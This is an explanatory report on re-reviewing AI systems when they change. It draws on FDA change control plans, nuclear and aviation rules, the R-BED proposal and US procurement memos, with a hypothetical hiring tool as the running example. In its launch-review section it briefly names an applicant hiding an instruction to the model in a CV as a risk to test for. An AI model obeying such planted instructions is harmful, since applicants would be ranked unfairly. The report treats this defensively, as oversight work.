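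Like Amodei's plan, the SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside AI companies, though these would be government evaluators. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, adds that the act would require companies to report incidents, impose civil penalties for violations and give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight.

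The evaluators would run their tests at fixed decision points but remain at the company continuously in between. An evaluator who works in the building may not have to wait for the company to report that engineers have switched off a safeguard or begun using a model for a new kind of work.

Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's trend continued, time horizons would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

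### Privacy, trade secrets and capture

Continuous oversight requires records of what people do with a system. Some of those records are intimate, as with the language models in therapy apps that Rao and colleagues mention. Deleting names does not fully protect users, because the times and details in an incident report may be enough to identify someone.

A company can reduce the danger by keeping raw logs in-house, deleting them on a schedule and showing outsiders only totals. Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use its models, reports patterns across many conversations. Its developers acknowledge that greater privacy means less detail, and that Clio cannot definitively establish what a user intended. Totals may be enough to show that a hiring tool shortlists fewer women than before, but an investigator will probably need individual records to find out why.

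Privacy rules can also obstruct checks that protect people. The retailer cannot compare shortlist rates between ethnic groups unless it knows applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as specially protected data. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal included a legal basis for providers and deployers to process such data, in exceptional cases and with safeguards, to detect and correct bias.

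Companies also object that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. The usual reply is that an evaluator can see confidential evidence and publish only the conclusion. For example, METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which judged how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published assessment, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

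METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other AI developers. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, even though another evaluator with the same access might have disagreed. The public would also have to trust a government evaluator bound by secrecy, although a second official could check the work.

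Capture is a more serious objection to resident evaluators. An inspector who spends every day with a company's staff may come to see problems as they do, or hope to work there. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review, which found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

Governments can limit the risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants, has long capped how many years an inspector may stay at one site. A law could also bar evaluators from joining a company for some time after evaluating it, and could leave the decision to stop a model to officials who work elsewhere. In AI, though, an evaluator who moves on takes away knowledge of one company's systems that took months to acquire, and few people have the skills to take over.

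The alternatives to government evaluators also have conflicts of interest. A company pays its internal monitoring team and usually its outside auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover. That suggestion concerned tests before release, after which evaluators can leave. Continuous oversight would keep them in place for years, so they would need stronger protection against capture.

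## The case for re-review when something changes

Evaluators who stay with a system for years spend much of their time checking things that have not changed. A fixed schedule can waste effort in the same way, and it can also leave a vendor's new model unexamined for most of a year. People who favour re-review argue that the effort should depend on what has changed, with a quick check for routine updates and a full review for changes that might undo the earlier conclusion. They also want reviewers to state in advance what would make each review invalid.

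### Why effort should follow change

Suppose the vendor ships 24 updates a year and a full review takes two weeks. Reviewing every update in full would take 48 weeks. If only four updates need a full review, and a day of tests is enough for each of the other twenty, the total falls to about 12 weeks. The saving depends on correctly identifying which updates need a full review, and most objections to this approach are about that step.

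A rule that treats all updates alike also gives vendors a reason to put off repairs. A company that finds a security flaw should not have to wait two months to fix it just because the fix counts as a change.

Users also have limited attention, so in *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) propose telling them only about changes that cross a threshold of importance. "Update opacity" arises when users cannot tell why the same input now produces a different output. A doctor may have learned over months when to trust a diagnostic tool, and an update can make that experience misleading. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that announcing every update would overload users, announcing none would leave them relying on outdated habits, and stopping updates would leave the system out of date as the world changes. Their argument is conceptual and illustrated with a medical example.

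Stating in advance what would end an approval also lets the reviewer set the conditions on their merits, before anyone is pressing for a particular change. Besides limiting the hiring tool's approval to one version and one use, the retailer's reviewer might require a recruiter to read at least one rejection in five. The approval would also lapse if someone connected a new source of staff data or if any group's impact ratio fell below 0.8. A manager who wants the video feature a year later will find it harder to argue that it doesn't need a new review. The vendor benefits too, because it knows which updates it can ship without asking.

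Some AI developers' safety policies contain triggers of this kind, but US medical device regulation has a more detailed system.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

A company authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device must generally apply again before changing the device's intended use or making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model can easily have such an effect, so a company that wanted to retrain every year might have to apply every year. The FDA proposed a remedy in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

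The remedy is a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests for each. The company submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. If the FDA approves them, the company can make the listed changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan. Plans are optional. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), follows a December 2024 version and recommends that a plan have three parts.

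The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA advises companies to include only a limited number, each specific enough to test. A company might plan to retrain the model on new data of the same type, make it work with another manufacturer's scanner, or improve it for a group of patients on whom data used to be scarce. In the description, the company also specifies how often it expects to update the model, whether software or people will make the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider plans under which a device updates itself, and suggests that companies set limits on the range of such updates.

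The modification protocol explains how the company will develop, test and release each change. The FDA divides it into four components:

- **Data management** covers how the company collects new data, checks its quality and establishes the right answer for each case. The company must also keep the test data apart from the data it uses for training.
- **Retraining** covers what the company will alter in the model and how.
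- **Performance evaluation** covers what prompts an evaluation, which measures and statistical methods the company will use, and what result the new version must reach.
- **Update procedures** cover when and how the company will release the new version, what it will tell users and how it will monitor the device afterwards. The guidance also prompts the company to consider when it would restore an earlier version.

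Keeping test data apart matters more when a company updates often. Suppose a version that isn't good enough has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the company tries 20 such versions, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A company could, in good faith, release a version that passed its tests only by luck. Fixing the number of test attempts in advance, or using fresh test data for each one, reduces this risk.

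The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes. For each change, the company compares the device with only that change to the unchanged device, and considers whether the change could harm patients or introduce bias. It then considers how the changes might affect each other and what would happen if it made all of them. Finally, it explains how the tests in the protocol keep the risks under control.

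Before making a change, the company checks whether the plan lists it and whether it has followed the protocol, including the performance targets. If both are true, the company records the change in its own quality system and goes ahead. Otherwise, it must work out whether the change needs a new submission, which it usually does. New intended uses need one, as do most changes to the conditions or patients that the device is for. A change to the plan itself generally needs one too, because otherwise a company could get a cautious plan approved and then loosen it.

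Breaking the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded". It is unlawful to sell such a device across state lines, and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

### One imaging device and two changes

The FDA illustrates the process with hypothetical software that reads chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. The software moves X-rays that suggest a misplaced tube up the radiologist's queue. The company's plan lists two changes: retraining the model to raise its sensitivity (the share of misplaced tubes it catches) to a stated level, and making the software work with more X-ray machines.

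The company collects new images, retrains the model and tests it as the protocol prescribes. Sensitivity reaches the target, and performance on the new machines is statistically equivalent to performance on the old ones. The company updates the labelling, records the change and releases the new version without a new submission.

The company then uses the same images to train a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The new model is as accurate as the one that checks feeding tubes, and the company wants to offer both in the same product. It still needs a new submission, because the plan doesn't mention pneumothorax. The FDA has never considered what a missed or falsely suspected collapsed lung would mean for these patients, or whether the company has tested the new model properly.

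Even a change listed in a plan can fall outside it. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so this change also needs a new submission.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a device for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The developer made the update under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly clears. The developer also had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients. It used each patient's data in no more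 than one of the training, tuning and test sets.

Few companies use such plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, the researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and said that the barriers had not been identified. Some companies may not intend to change their devices, while others may prefer to apply when a change is ready rather than commit to tests years ahead.

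The public can't always see what the FDA approved. Eglovitch reports that 90% of the plans had a public list of changes, but only 72% had public information on all four elements the researchers looked for: the changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the company would notify users. The FDA has authorised dozens of devices with plans, but these figures don't cover whether those devices performed better or had fewer recalls, so they don't show that the plans make patients safer.

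### Who approves changes to reactors and aircraft

An FDA plan covers only changes that the company foresaw. Nuclear and aviation regulators have older rules that sort any change by who may approve it.

An American nuclear plant operates under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its safety analysis report describes the plant and the accidents that engineers have analysed. The operator constantly replaces equipment and rewrites procedures. The federal rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets the operator change what the report describes without asking the NRC first, unless the change alters the plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, or meets one of eight criteria.

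Four of the criteria require approval if a change would more than minimally raise the frequency of an accident already analysed, the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety, or the consequences of either. Two more require it if the change could cause a type of accident that nobody has analysed, or a malfunction with a new kind of result. The last two cover changes to the design limits that protect the barriers around radioactive material, and departures from the report's methods of calculation. If a change meets none of these criteria, the operator must write down why, keep that record and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

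The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides changes to an aircraft's design into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects whether the aircraft is fit to fly. Every other change is major. A manufacturer can approve a minor change by a method the FAA has accepted, without first sending the agency supporting data. For a major change, it must submit evidence that the altered aircraft meets the safety requirements. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to reinvestigate almost the whole design, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate, as it would for a new aircraft.

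In practice the FAA delegates much of the compliance checking to manufacturers' employees, so government engineers don't always look closely at a major change.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear rule's most useful idea for AI is to ask whether the earlier safety analysis still covers the system, however small the change. The retailer could apply this test to its hiring tool. Moving the tool to a faster server might take months of engineering without creating a new way to treat applicants unfairly. But switching on video analysis, which might take an afternoon, could lead the tool to penalise applicants for an accent or a facial difference. Nobody considered those risks when the tool only read CVs, so the retailer would need to review it again even if the overall error rate stayed the same.

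Requiring operators to explain in writing why a change needs no approval would also work for AI systems, because inspectors could then challenge the explanation. But the method depends on a baseline as thorough as a plant's safety analysis report, and many organisations have nothing like that for their AI systems.

The effects of a change are much harder to predict in AI. An engineer who replaces a pump can calculate the new flow and look up how often pumps of that type have failed, but nobody can calculate what a new sentence in a system prompt will do. Anthropic's instruction to make Claude Code less wordy seemed to concern only style, yet it contributed to worse code. A rule that lets a company proceed if a change increases risk only minimally is hard to apply when the company can't estimate the increase beforehand.

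The FDA's plans partly avoid this problem, because a company has to test the changed device instead of predicting its behaviour. That works best when the device has a narrow task with a right answer, such as detecting a misplaced tube. A general-purpose assistant has thousands of uses, and no small set of measures covers them all. Tests can also miss a real decline, as Anthropic's test suites did at first in the spring of 2026.

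Control is also more divided in AI. A nuclear operator decides what to change in its own plant, but the retailer may not know that its vendor has changed the model. Re-review would require the vendor to tell the retailer about changes, and perhaps to keep the old version available while the retailer tests the new one. AI products change more often than reactors, so a company can't write a long engineering evaluation for every update. It could automate the tests for routine updates and have people write evaluations only for the rest.

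### A proposal for AI systems

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a detailed scheme for deciding which evidence a change affects. Srivastava, an independent researcher who published the paper in November 2026, writes that no part of the proposal has been empirically validated and lists seven hypotheses that others could test.

R-BED separates four activities that organisations often treat as one. A calendar review checks whether the evidence and the approval are still current when they reach their expiry date. Continuous monitoring shows whether a measurement has crossed a threshold. In a scheduled challenge, a team deliberately causes failures to see whether the safeguards work. An event-triggered reassessment checks whether particular evidence still holds after an event such as a change, an incident, drift or an extension of what the system is allowed to do.

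The usual choice between fixed reviews and monitoring leaves out scheduled challenges. If the retailer's dashboard shows no wrong rejections, the tool may be working well, or the recruiter may have stopped looking for them. The retailer can test whether the recruiter is still looking by slipping some clearly qualified applicants into the rejected pile and counting how many the recruiter reinstates.

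Under R-BED, each piece of evidence has a record of the configuration that produced it, an owner and a date for review. The record also lists the components that the evidence depends on, such as the model, the prompt or a data source, and how heavily it depends on each. When a component changes, the size of the change and the degree of dependence determine what happens:

| Size of the change | Evidence depends critically on the component | Component is relevant to the evidence | Component is peripheral to the evidence |
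|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that someone must repeat the test before anyone uses the evidence for new decisions, although the evidence can support the existing approval until a set deadline. If evidence is invalid, it can't support new decisions or the existing approval, and whoever authorised the system must reconsider that approval. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, so a company can't avoid work by leaving the list blank.

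Srivastava gives the example of a hypothetical customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A major change to its model invalidates the evidence that the agent cannot complete a refund above its limit. The company must also retest whether the agent keeps one customer's data from another. A monitoring drill needs only a human check, and a record of how quickly staff detect problems is unaffected. The company therefore repeats the tests that the new model puts in doubt and keeps its other evidence.

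The table works only if somebody can judge how large a change is before testing it. In the same invented example, all the evidence remains valid after a patch to the system prompt. Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code was a short edit that a company might well have classed as a patch. A safer default would be to run a few automated tests after every prompt edit and use the results to judge whether the edit was minor.

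Srivastava also acknowledges that nobody knows how much work it would take to maintain these records at scale. A large company might have hundreds of AI systems, each with dozens of records. If a record leaves out a dependency, outdated evidence could remain in force.

### When companies judge their own changes

Every regime described here relies on the company to classify its own changes, at least at first. The company usually knows the system best, but it saves time and money when it classifies a change as routine.

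Changes to physical parts can also have effects that engineers don't expect, as happened at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California. Its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators at two reactors and used the 50.59 process, which requires written reasons, to conclude that most of the redesign needed no licence amendment. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked after less than a year in use. Engineers found that tubes had been vibrating and wearing each other away. Neither reactor restarted, and the company closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency's inspectors had missed an opportunity in 2009 to question the company's evaluation.

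Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company changes a design during certification. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing raised the limit on this movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

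Supporters of re-review reply that someone independent should check how companies sort their changes. A regulator could take a random sample of the updates that a company called routine, rerun the tests and penalise mistakes. It could look more closely at companies that had misjudged changes before. This costs much less than approving every update, and a company that expects inspection has a reason to be careful. R-BED grades evidence by how independent its source is, from the team that built or runs the system to an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. For systems that could cause severe or irreversible harm, it doesn't accept evidence from the builders or operators alone.

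San Onofre weakens this reply, since the NRC did inspect the operator's evaluation. Inspectors who check a sample catch mistakes only if they understand the system and have time to question the company's reasoning. AI evaluators with those skills are scarce, as supporters of fixed reviews point out. Sampling also comes after the change, so it suits updates that a company can reverse. A regulator would have good reason to require prior approval for changes that the company cannot reverse.

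### When small changes add up

A company can review every change to a system and still end up with one it would not have approved at the start. If a hiring tool passes review whenever its accuracy is no more than two percentage points below the previous version's, it could lose 20 points over ten updates without failing a review. If the company instead compared each version with the one it originally approved, the total permitted loss would stay at two points.

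The choice of baseline therefore matters as much as the size of the permitted change. In one FDA example, a company retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms, but each new version's sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA also protects against gradual decline from one product to the next. Many devices reach the market by showing that they are equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device had a plan, the new one must match the version that existed before any changes were made under that plan.

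The nuclear rule treats changes the operator has already made as part of the safety analysis report, so the operator compares each new change with the current plant. Several minimal increases can therefore add up to a large one, unless another review covers the total.

A fixed baseline protects only the qualities that the company measures, and small changes may accumulate elsewhere. The hiring tool could keep its accuracy while it gained access to attendance records, then performance reviews, then the power to send rejections automatically. R-BED's table would not account for some of this, because it treats each change separately. Srivastava says that it does not model the accumulation of many patches, and suggests that organisations set their own limit. The retailer might require a full review after ten routine updates or three new permissions, even if nobody had objected to any of them.

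The other common reply is a periodic backstop, a full review on a set date that does not rely on the earlier sorting. R-BED includes one, and its illustrative limits on how long an approval may last are 90 days for the systems that need the closest attention, 180 days for the next tier and a year for the two lowest tiers. A backstop can be less frequent than an ordinary calendar review because re-reviews should already have caught most of the important changes. It limits how long a misjudged update can go unnoticed, and it covers changes that no one submits for approval, such as a recruiter gradually reading fewer rejections.

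## What a review examines before purchase and before launch

A re-review compares the current system with a baseline, which has to be created before anything changes. An organisation that buys an AI system normally has two chances to create one. It can examine the product on offer when it chooses a supplier, and it can examine the version it has set up, connected to its own data and operated by its own staff, before anyone relies on it. A company that builds its own system has only the second chance.

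### Before purchase

A purchase review works best if it starts with the task, before anyone looks at products. Suppose the retailer in CERRE's example receives 40,000 applications a year for shop jobs and takes three weeks to answer each one. The HR manager records what is wrong with the current process and measures how well it works, including how often two recruiters agree about the same applicant. Without those measurements, nobody can tell whether the tool improved anything. The measurements may also show that a shorter application form would solve the problem.

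The manager then writes down the intended purpose. The tool will rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, recruiters will make the decisions, and nobody will use the ranking for promotions.

The retailer next examines the vendor's evidence. It needs to know which version of the tool was tested, with what settings, on whose applications, and by whom. Good results on graduates applying to banks are weak evidence of how the tool will perform on teenagers applying for weekend work. A vendor that built its tool on another company's model may be unable to answer questions about the training data, and the retailer should record those gaps as well as the answers.

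The most useful evidence comes from the retailer's own cases. The retailer could run 500 past applications through each competing tool and compare the rankings. It is hard to decide what the right ranking would have been, because past hiring decisions contain mistakes. Two experienced recruiters could independently rank the applications again, with a third settling their disagreements. If a tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor will have access to the applications, but the retailer can keep the recruiters' rankings private so that the vendor can't adjust the tool to match them.

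The contract largely determines what the retailer can learn later. The retailer needs the right to export logs showing the input, score, version and settings for each application, and to run its own tests or send in an auditor. Exit terms should specify the format in which the retailer gets its data back, how long access continues after the contract ends, and what help the vendor will give with a move to a competitor.

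The contract should also require notice when the model changes, but notice alone doesn't let the buyer check the replacement. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that private buyers copy a federal contract clause that combines notice of a change with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer. Zava acknowledges that private buyers lack the government's bargaining power. A small retailer that has to accept standard terms could repeat its 500 applications every week to look for unannounced changes.

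At the end of the review, one person decides whether to buy the system, with advice from legal, security and recruitment staff. The review record should contain the intended purpose, the version and settings tested, the test cases and results, the unanswered questions and any conditions on use.

### What US federal agencies must do

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made many of these steps part of federal policy in April 2025. Its memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), governs purchases and has applied to new solicitations and contract renewals since the end of September 2025. It excludes national security systems and common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text.

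OMB's companion memorandum, M-25-21, set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

| Stage | What agencies must do | What OMB only encourages or asks them to consider |
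|---|---|---|
| Before award | Test the offered system as far as practicable | See it demonstrated in conditions close to real use |
| In the contract | Secure regular monitoring and evaluation, access and time for tests, protection against lock-in, and a ban on training commercial models on non-public agency data without consent | Make new versions meet performance standards before deployment, or restore the old version if they fail; require notice of new AI features |
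| Before high-impact use | Test the system, complete an impact assessment, get an independent review and have someone sign to accept the risk | Give the decision to an official who is accountable for the programme's results |
| During high-impact use | Monitor for harm and for changes, train operators, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate | Decide in advance what would justify ending use |

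The wording is weakest on changes to a system. An agency must secure the right to test a system, but it need only consider asking the vendor to announce new features. OMB gives quarterly and biannual evaluation as examples. If a vendor adds a feature the day after a quarterly evaluation without telling the agency, the agency may use the feature untested for almost three months.

The impact assessment under M-25-21 is close to a complete baseline. It covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It also includes a schedule for reassessment and the requirements that apply after a "significant modification", meaning an update or change of use that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and any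 comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk.

Agencies often lack access to a vendor's model. In that case, M-25-21 directs them to send questions to the service and observe the outputs, or to give the vendor test data and obtain the results. The second option is hard to reconcile with M-25-22, under which the vendor should not have access to the data an agency uses for independent evaluation. An agency that gives the vendor its test data would need to hold back another set to test the model on cases the vendor has not seen.

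Agencies can also avoid the minimum practices in some cases. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

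An official can also decide that a use isn't high-impact. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for federal hiring decisions, including screening before employment. But Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category. Yet a manager who formally makes the decision may rarely look beyond the first page of a list ranked by AI. Employers in New York City use a similar distinction when they decide whether the city's audit law covers their tools.

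Some agencies have gone further, such as the Department of Homeland Security, whose October 2026 directive lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including a ban on a particular use (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues more generally that the discretion M-25-21 gives agencies makes consistent implementation harder.

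OMB added to its 2025 rules in December with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued as M-26-04. The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies so that contracts for language models include terms on political neutrality and accuracy. It lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. Vendors must supply documents on the model's training, the steps taken to reduce risks, and its scores on tests of accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

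The clause that Zava recommends comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing. GSA issued it before completing formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*) and made it mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. The clause gives federal buyers much of what M-25-22 left optional, since an agency that receives notice can also try the replacement model.

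The clause is less clear about what counts as passing. It reserves the government's right to evaluate language models for "unsolicited ideological content". In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that people could interpret the phrase very differently. A vendor can't prepare for such a test, and two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

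### A trial run of US defence purchasing

A rule requiring an agency to monitor a system doesn't specify which results should lead to a new approval. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, looked for instructions on this in the guidance behind the Software Acquisition Pathway, the US Defense Department's main process for buying software.

The researchers traced two hypothetical purchases through the planning documents that the purchasing process requires. One was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights, included to separate problems specific to AI from problems with the process as a whole. They examined five episodes in each purchase: data rights, testing, cybersecurity, lifecycle management and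 human oversight.

For the targeting system, they rated the guidance on testing "explicit" and the guidance on the other four episodes "partial". In the lifecycle episode, they found no clear triggers for detecting drift, retraining the model or reauthorising it. A programme office could therefore treat a new model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs. The existing guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner, whose behaviour changes only when someone alters the program or its data.

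The gap may be wider than these ratings show. Lugo and Davis credit M-25-22 with much of the guidance on monitoring and updates, but that memorandum does not apply to AI bought as part of a national security system. A system that recommends targets for weapons would almost certainly be one, so the programme office would have less guidance to follow.

The study covers only planning, and one of its two researchers assigned all the ratings. It shows that the written guidance leaves re-authorisation vague, but real programmes may set their own triggers or fail to follow good ones. Lugo and Davis recommend that every AI programme define its triggers for retraining, rollback and re-authorisation in its support plan, which staff write before the system enters use.

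### Before launch

A launch review examines the system that people will use. Since the vendor's demonstration, the retailer has chosen its shortlist cut-off, connected the tool to its applicant database and decided how many rejections a recruiter will read.

The review begins with a risk assessment, which lists what could go wrong, who would be harmed and how badly, and how anyone would find out. For example, the tool might mark down people who took time off to care for a relative. An applicant might hide an instruction to the model in a CV, or recruiters might approve the ranking without reading it. For each risk, the retailer specifies a test and a safeguard, or records why it accepts the risk without them.

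It then sets acceptance thresholds, the results the tool must achieve before launch. It should set them before seeing any results, because a manager who has already announced a launch date is likely to find reasons to accept a near miss. The sample must also be large enough to show whether the tool meets the thresholds. Suppose the retailer requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and tests the tool on 200 men and 200 women. The tool shortlists 30% of the men and 24% of the women, which gives a ratio of exactly 0.8. But the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 0.58 to 1.11, so the tool could strongly favour men or slightly favour women. With 5,000 people in each group, the interval narrows to between about 0.75 and 0.85.

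A single run of each test can mislead as well, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. Two tools with the same single-run score can have very different faults. Imagine that one tool misjudges the same 3% of applications every time, while another misjudges a random 3% on each run. Both score 97% on one run. After five runs, the first tool has still judged 97% of the applications correctly every time, but the second has done so for only:

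0.97^5 ≈ 86%

The retailer could look for a pattern in the first tool's errors, such as misjudging CVs in an unusual format, and send those applications to a recruiter. It can't do this with the second tool, because that tool could misjudge any application. The retailer would have to average several scores for each applicant or have people check more of the decisions.

The retailer can test for this by scoring each application ten times, then repeating the exercise with the same facts in different words. Applicants whose scores fall on both sides of the cut-off are being selected partly by chance.

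Even good test results justify only a limited start. In a staged rollout, the retailer might first let the tool score applications without showing recruiters the results, then use it in a few shops, and expand only if it continues to meet the thresholds. Each stage should last for a set number of applications, not a set period. If a serious error affects one application in 1,000, a stage with 100 applications has less than a 10% chance of including such an error.

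The retailer also needs to record which version each applicant encountered, because a decline in performance is harder to notice when changes reach people at different times, as they did with Claude Code.

A rollback plan sets out how to return to the previous arrangement and who can order the return. At a first launch there is no earlier version, so the retailer must keep enough recruiters to process applications by hand. The retailer should rehearse the switch, because an untested plan may depend on a database that someone has since shut down. Turning off the tool doesn't undo rejections it has already caused, so the plan should also explain how staff will use the logs to find and reconsider those applicants.

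Finally, a named owner decides whether to launch. For the hiring tool, this might be the head of recruitment, who is responsible for the quality of hiring and can stop the tool without asking the people who installed it. The owner signs a record of the approved version, prompt, settings, connections, human checks, test results and remaining risks. This launch record replaces the purchase record as the main baseline, though the purchase record still shows what the vendor promised.

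### When a launch happens

A review before launch depends on knowing when the launch is, which is often unclear. In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version and compares their results with everyone else's. Its engineers may consider this an experiment, but if the system screens job applicants, anyone the new version rejects still loses a chance at a job. In a private preview, a few selected customers use a product before general release, often for real work. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a product's release, but not tests in real-world conditions.

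A sensible rule is to hold the launch review before the system's output first affects a real decision. Under this rule, the retailer could run the tool in the background without a launch review but would need one before an A/B test with live applicants. The federal exemption for pilots doesn't follow this rule, because even a small pilot can affect real people. OMB limits the risk by requiring certification and, where possible, letting people opt out.

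Use by a developer's own staff is harder to classify. Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how laws and proposals in the United States and Europe treat AI that a company uses only internally in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Such systems can have fewer safeguards than public products and more access, for example to private code or the computers that train new models. Customers and outside researchers never see them, so regulators are less likely to learn of problems.

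Laws and proposed laws set different starting points for review. The EU AI Act covers systems that a provider supplies for its own use, which Kwon and Casper think would include most internal use. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would ban deployment by developers that don't comply, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer could reasonably disagree with a regulator about whether planned internal use is extensive enough to require a review.

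A system may come into use gradually, with no single decision to review. For example, a few researchers try a model, colleagues begin to rely on it, and someone gives it permission to change code. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March its abilities may be substantially different, although each change looked minor. Both state laws require quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use, but regulators receive the company's account without the underlying test results.

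The paper suggests that a legal duty could begin when a system does work the company relies on, gains access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. This approach follows the risk closely but depends on what the company reports. The duty could instead begin once the company has used a set amount of computing power to run the model. Regulators could check that more easily, but the limit might cover a harmless system that staff use heavily and miss a dangerous one that they rarely use. The paper analyses legal texts as they stood in January 2026 and doesn't measure how often internal systems escape review.

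A developer can also create a decision point by blocking a model's access to private code and the computers that train new models until a named person approves it for use by staff. An experiment then can't turn into staff use without that approval. The company would still be reviewing itself, and someone would have to check that engineers don't widen the model's access without asking.

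## What a review examines at updates, new tool connections and retirement

At an update, a reviewer mostly compares the new version with the approved one. A new tool connection gives the system abilities that nobody tested at launch, and retirement removes something that people and other systems may rely on.

### Comparing an old version with a new one

If the hiring tool's vendor replaces the language model inside it, the retailer should run its launch tests on both versions, with the same applications and scoring. Reusing the old version's original results could lead the retailer to blame the new model for a difference caused by an edited prompt or a stricter marker.

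The test set contains 1,000 past applications, and experienced recruiters have agreed which applicants belonged on the shortlist. The results might look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%. But the new version fails on 40 applications (4%) that the old one judged correctly, while it corrects 60 (6%) that the old one got wrong:

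90% − 4% + 6% = 92%

An update that corrected 20 applications and broke none would produce the same averages, but recruiters would find it much easier to work with. They check the cases where they know the old version tends to go wrong, and have no reason to check the ones it has always handled well.

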